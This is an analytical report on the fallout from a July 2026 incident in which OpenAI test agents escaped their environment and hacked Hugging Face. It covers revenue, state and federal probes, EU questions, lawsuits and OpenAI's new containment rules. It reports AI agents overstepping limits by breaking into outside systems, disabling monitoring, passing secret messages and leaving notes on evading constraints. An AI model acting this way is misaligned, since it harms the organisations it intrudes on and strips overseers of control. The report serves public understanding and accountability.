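The timing of sales is good evidence that customers did not leave in large numbers over the attack. Customers knew about it from 21 July, and news coverage was heaviest in the following weeks, so a mass departure should have hurt third-quarter sales most. But annualised sales at the end of September were well above the quarter's average rate of $40 billion, so sales were still growing two months after the attack.

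But the insiders' explanation for the stall is incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, six weeks after revenue should have started growing, so the model's poor reception can't explain a flat October. The surge that followed GPT-6 may have faded, and Anthropic was competing hard for the programmers and businesses that OpenAI wanted. Some customers may also have become more cautious about OpenAI's safety, but the report has no figures to support that.

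The revenue also doesn't rule out a smaller reaction. Suppose the attack cost OpenAI a hypothetical 2% of its third-quarter revenue. Without it, the company would have earned $10.2 billion and grown by 53% instead of 50%. Nobody outside OpenAI could detect that $200 million loss, though it would be twice what Delangue had asked for. The launch of GPT-6 alone could have offset a much larger loss.

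Large companies also react slowly. Many sign contracts for a year or more and review their suppliers when those contracts expire, so a customer that lost confidence in July might not leave until the following spring. The figures for October and November could include the first few of these decisions, but most would come later.

The attack may also have affected sales indirectly, through its effect on OpenAI's products. OpenAI stopped some training in August to improve its security, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If these measures made its autumn models weaker than they would have been, customers who had never heard of Hugging Face could have chosen a competitor's better product. No evidence yet connects the delays to GPT-6.2.

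OpenAI could come close to isolating the effect by using its own records to compare business customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before 21 July with similar customers whose contracts came up just after. It could then check whether the second group left more often or bought less. The best evidence would come from renewals in late July and August, because the September launch would complicate later comparisons. OpenAI has no obvious reason to publish the answer, although investors might ask for it before a public listing.

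Investors became more worried in the autumn. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation, and the round valued it at $1.25 trillion. The Journal's report links investors' concern to OpenAI's finances and to unease in the stock market. OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic and had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Forlini predicted in August that OpenAI's handling of the attack would affect its initial share price, but this can't be tested until the company goes public.

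### Customers who left over safety

Forlini's articles on the pressure on OpenAI and the Journal's articles on its slowing sales don't name any business that left OpenAI because of the attack. This is only weak evidence that none did, because companies rarely announce a change of software supplier. A business that moved only some of its work away from OpenAI would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A few cancelled contracts would also be hard to notice among the thousands of new ones.

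Hugging Face itself is the clearest case of a company changing models during the affair, and it did so because the safeguards on commercial models were too strict. When it began investigating the break-in, it submitted the attacker's commands to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from a criminal. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

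Hugging Face did not name the providers, and it didn't yet know that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, so they would depend less on the large developers. OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its program for trusted defenders, and within days of the attack it was helping the company use its models.

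## How governments responded to the July 2026 attack

Hugging Face decided against suing OpenAI, and no business is known to have left the company over the attack. But 15 state attorneys general threatened OpenAI with legal action thirteen days after it took responsibility, and California sued it on 16 November. The White House instead accepted a voluntary pledge from the leading developers. No court or regulator has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

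| 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Warned OpenAI and told it to keep its records |
| 29 August | European Commission | Sent its first formal questions to AI developers |
| Early September | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| 29 September | President Trump | Signed a voluntary accord with six companies |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an inquiry that it had begun in the summer |
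| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | European Commission | Asked both companies about specific incidents |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

### A letter from 15 states

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They accused OpenAI of turning off its models' safeguards without checking that the test environment was isolated. All 15 were Republicans, so pressure on the company also came from the president's own party.

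The attorneys general also argued that OpenAI had been warned. One agent had apparently left notes telling future versions of itself how to get around the company's constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The attorneys general took these details from a Reuters report and their account of the intrusion from Hugging Face's published timeline. They had not yet done their own investigation, and would have had little to put in a letter without Hugging Face's disclosures and Reuters's sources.

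They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve 11 categories of material, including the agents' notes and any staff complaints about safeguards. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in court. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

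The attorneys general were right that dangerous tests need a secure laboratory, but their request that OpenAI stop testing is debatable. They did not ask it to pause the training that made the tests necessary, and if OpenAI had kept training without testing, it would have known less about its increasingly capable models.

The letter could not compel OpenAI to do any of this, and the 15 states have not sued together over the attack. Six of them were among the eight that sued in October over ChatGPT's effects on users. In September, Florida asked the judge in its existing case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

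### Subpoenas from Sacramento and Washington

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. He opened a formal investigation of the July attack in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. The California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta had also joined attorneys general of both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models.

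The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed its own inquiry on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry covers several developers. Two weeks later the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Those demands could be useful because a company's suppliers and testing partners may hold records that it has not kept or would prefer not to share, though FTC investigations can take years.

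### Whether European law covers a laboratory escape

The European Commission gained new powers under the AI Act on 2 August and first used them within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

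On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded, which models were involved, and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she gave two reasons: Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty therefore can't help with incidents that developers have not noticed.

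OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the European Commission's questions by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still only studying their answers.

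The European Commission may first face a legal fight over whether the AI Act applies to the attack. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees, saying that the Act does not apply during a test but does once a model escapes and affects the European market.

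The Commission has a reasonable case. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of developing them as well as selling them, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack. But an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company's servers hardly affected the European market. That may be why the Commission wants to know which incidents affected European organisations.

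### A pledge that is "morally binding"

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and to have a board committee at each company review the auditors' reports. They also agreed to monitor models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

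Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Elon Musk compared the accord to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own. The accord sets no penalty for a breach. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and she calls it "deeply unimpressive".

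Her criticism is fair, but the pledge does address the right problem. It applies to models in training and to unintended break-ins, so it covers incidents like the July attack, which California's SB 53 did not. Unlike SB 53, however, it has no penalties. The signatories left open the possibility that governments would later write some of the pledge's terms into law.

A public promise can have legal consequences even if a company calls it voluntary. If a company tells customers that outside auditors check its models when none do, a state can argue that the company deceived those customers. The executives may therefore have given attorneys general new statements to compare with the companies' conduct.

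### The lawsuit that Hugging Face did not bring

On the evening of the White House ceremony, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, and to make the company develop its models more safely. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that once Hugging Face had ruled out legal action and agreed to join Nvidia, it was important that "somebody do it".

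LASST relies on a California law against hacking. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) explains that the group invokes it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful business practices. One weakness of the case is that LASST does not know of any intrusion into its own computers, so it has to show some other injury. It argues that it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to explain the attack to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

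The anti-hacking law also requires that the access be intentional, and OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST replied that developers can't escape the consequences of unsafe decisions by claiming that an AI did it. That is a persuasive argument about responsibility, but a judge could agree that OpenAI was careless and still find that it didn't intend the access. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

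### California's case, step by step

As attorney general, Bonta can sue on the public's behalf, so he does not need to show that the attack cost his office anything. On 16 November he filed a 31-page complaint with two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls.

The Unfair Competition Law bars businesses from unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. According to a summary in The Vanguard USA (2026), the claim under this law alleges that OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The claim also covers OpenAI's public statements. Bonta's office says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

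The claim about misleading statements resembles the one in the eight states' suits over ChatGPT. It may be easier to prove than California's other claims because OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes. The company's defence will depend on the exact wording of its assurances, since a promise of constant oversight would be easier to call false than a general statement that it takes safety seriously.

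Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger that unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. This claim looks harder to prove because the known intrusions affected particular organisations, so the state has to rely heavily on possible future harms, such as attacks on hospitals, banks or power grids. OpenAI can answer that testing a model's hacking skills has great social value because it reveals dangers before release, but the state can accept that and still object to testing in insecure environments.

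The two sides will also argue about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those warnings are weak evidence by themselves, since the company could have foreseen criminals misusing its models without foreseeing hundreds of agents breaking out together. OpenAI will find it harder to explain why it resumed testing in July after agents had reached the internet without permission in May.

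### The 80 incidents

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent that used a forbidden website to pass a message might count the same as one that broke into a server, so the figure does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks. International Business Times UK stresses that the company reported these cases and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 hacks.

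Some of the other cases sound serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't check this without a list of the incidents, and the state says OpenAI has refused to supply the details.

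*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have given those briefings and still withheld important documents.

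### What California could win

The state wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. It also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. That penalty would apply to each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the total would be:

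80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $75,000 a minute, so this would cost it a little over five minutes of revenue. If the court instead counted customers and found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians, a number chosen only for illustration, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant, or about 23 days' revenue.

A court order could matter more than the money. In an interview for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thought *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A lawsuit might even produce the complete record that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had asked for, but Myrow points out that a settlement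 before trial could prevent that.

No court has ruled on California's allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer them at trial.

### Why an old consumer law reached further than SB 53

SB 53 did not apply to the July attack because the damage fell below the threshold in its reporting rule. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. It applies to any business, whether or not its product is on sale, and the state can use it against misleading statements as well as dangerous practices.

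The Unfair Competition Law is broad, so it doesn't specify how to isolate a test environment or how closely to watch 700 agents. A judge would have to decide after the event what safeguards were adequate, and other developers would have to guess how the ruling applies to them. A good AI law would give them clearer instructions, even if the older law is a useful backstop.

The state can also use its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI on the company's reorganisation. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the agreement is binding, and OpenAI's safety committee must review each model. This gives Bonta grounds to ask what the committee knew about the July tests. It is less clear whether the committee had to review those tests, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model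 involved.

Bonta gave up his strongest leverage when he let the reorganisation proceed, and critics thought he had settled for too little. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, urged him in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, although its complaint then was about OpenAI's charitable mission. As reported, the November lawsuit does not allege a breach of the agreement.

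### Suing a company that the state depends on

California had strong financial reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of it. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

Dependence did not prevent a lawsuit, but it may have influenced what the state asked for. Other plaintiffs wanted more drastic remedies.

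| Plaintiff | Defendants | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, in its September motion | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| LASST | OpenAI | No unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| Public Citizen and other non-profits, 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No further development of the most advanced models |
| California | OpenAI | Secure testing, better monitoring, penalties and profits |

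California's demands would let OpenAI keep building and selling more powerful models, and keep paying taxes. This fits the idea that regulators punish a company lightly when they depend on it. It also fits a simpler explanation: a judge is more likely to order a company to fix its laboratory than to stop its research. Bonta's role matters too, because he enforces the law and does not write the budget. Governor Gavin Newsom does have to balance the budget, and he also tightened oversight that autumn. CBS News reports that he signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

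### OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

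He is right that the problem is common. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 test runs after the July attack and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Meta reported a similar case. California has not sued either company. If OpenAI alone has to pay for slower, safer testing, its less careful competitors could gain an advantage.

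But the cases differ. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected services after a testing partner mistakenly left an internet connection open. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws and attacked for more than two days, after weeks of warnings. OpenAI had an unusually large number of known incidents, though this may partly reflect how hard it looked for them. Pusateri's argument is a better reason to investigate the other developers than to excuse OpenAI, and the FTC and the European Commission are already investigating or questioning Anthropic too. If California wins, the records of OpenAI's rivals could become evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

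### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made large changes before any government forced it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the strongest models continually test whether their own containment holds. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the model must pass one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

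A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone must first recognize the need for that order. In July, OpenAI took about nine days to link the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models, so earlier detection would help more than a faster shutdown.

The pauses also had a commercial cost. On 28 September OpenAI held back the imminent release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not meet its safety standards. By then Florida had asked for its court order, and California and the FTC were investigating. But OpenAI had found the latest problems in its own review, and the July attack had given it reason to be careful even without official pressure such as Iowa's letter. The official pressure and the company's own alarm came too close together to separate their effects.

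OpenAI also became more open about incidents. It notified affected organisations and began to publish cases unrelated to Hugging Face. Such disclosure is voluntary, so the company decides what to count and how much to explain. It described 80 cases to California, more than it had revealed to the public.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should monitor models in training for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not agents passing secret messages over the internet or disabling monitoring inside OpenAI, which were the kinds of warning that mattered before July.

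Some people were unconvinced by the request. The Next Web reports that the legislative session was in its final days, so OpenAI risked little by asking. Nathan Calvin, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February, welcomed the proposal but found the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. These criticisms concern OpenAI's motives and record, and the amendment would be an improvement even if the company proposed it for selfish reasons.

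### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

California built much of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers may conclude that they should disclose less or search less hard for incidents, since a company that never reviews its old test runs has none to report. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it searched for them, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that other cases remain undiscovered.

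The worry that legal action will discourage disclosure is strongest for research. Bonta cited a report in which OpenAI found that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Publishing that finding helped every developer and regulator. If it also helps a state win penalties, OpenAI's lawyers will want to review the next such report before the company publishes it. The non-profits that sued five companies in November similarly quoted executives' warnings that AI might destroy civilisation, which gives executives a reason to sound more optimistic.

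The objection is weaker for the main incident, which OpenAI could not have kept secret because Hugging Face announced it first. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding records. A developer that spoke accurately and answered the state's questions would avoid that part of the case. If governments excused every incident that a company reported, a company could attack others repeatedly without penalty as long as it reported each attack.

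Whether concealment pays depends partly on the chance of discovery. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in penalties and bad press, while hiding it costs $50 million if the truth comes out. These numbers are invented. Hiding it is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below:

$10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%

That chance may well be low for most incidents, because OpenAI told California about more cases than outside researchers had found. A government could halve the threshold to 10% by halving the cost of honest reporting or doubling the penalty for concealment. American aviation regulators use a version of the first method. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for developers that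 report an incident within days and hand over the full record, and keep heavy penalties for those that ignore warnings or hide what they find.
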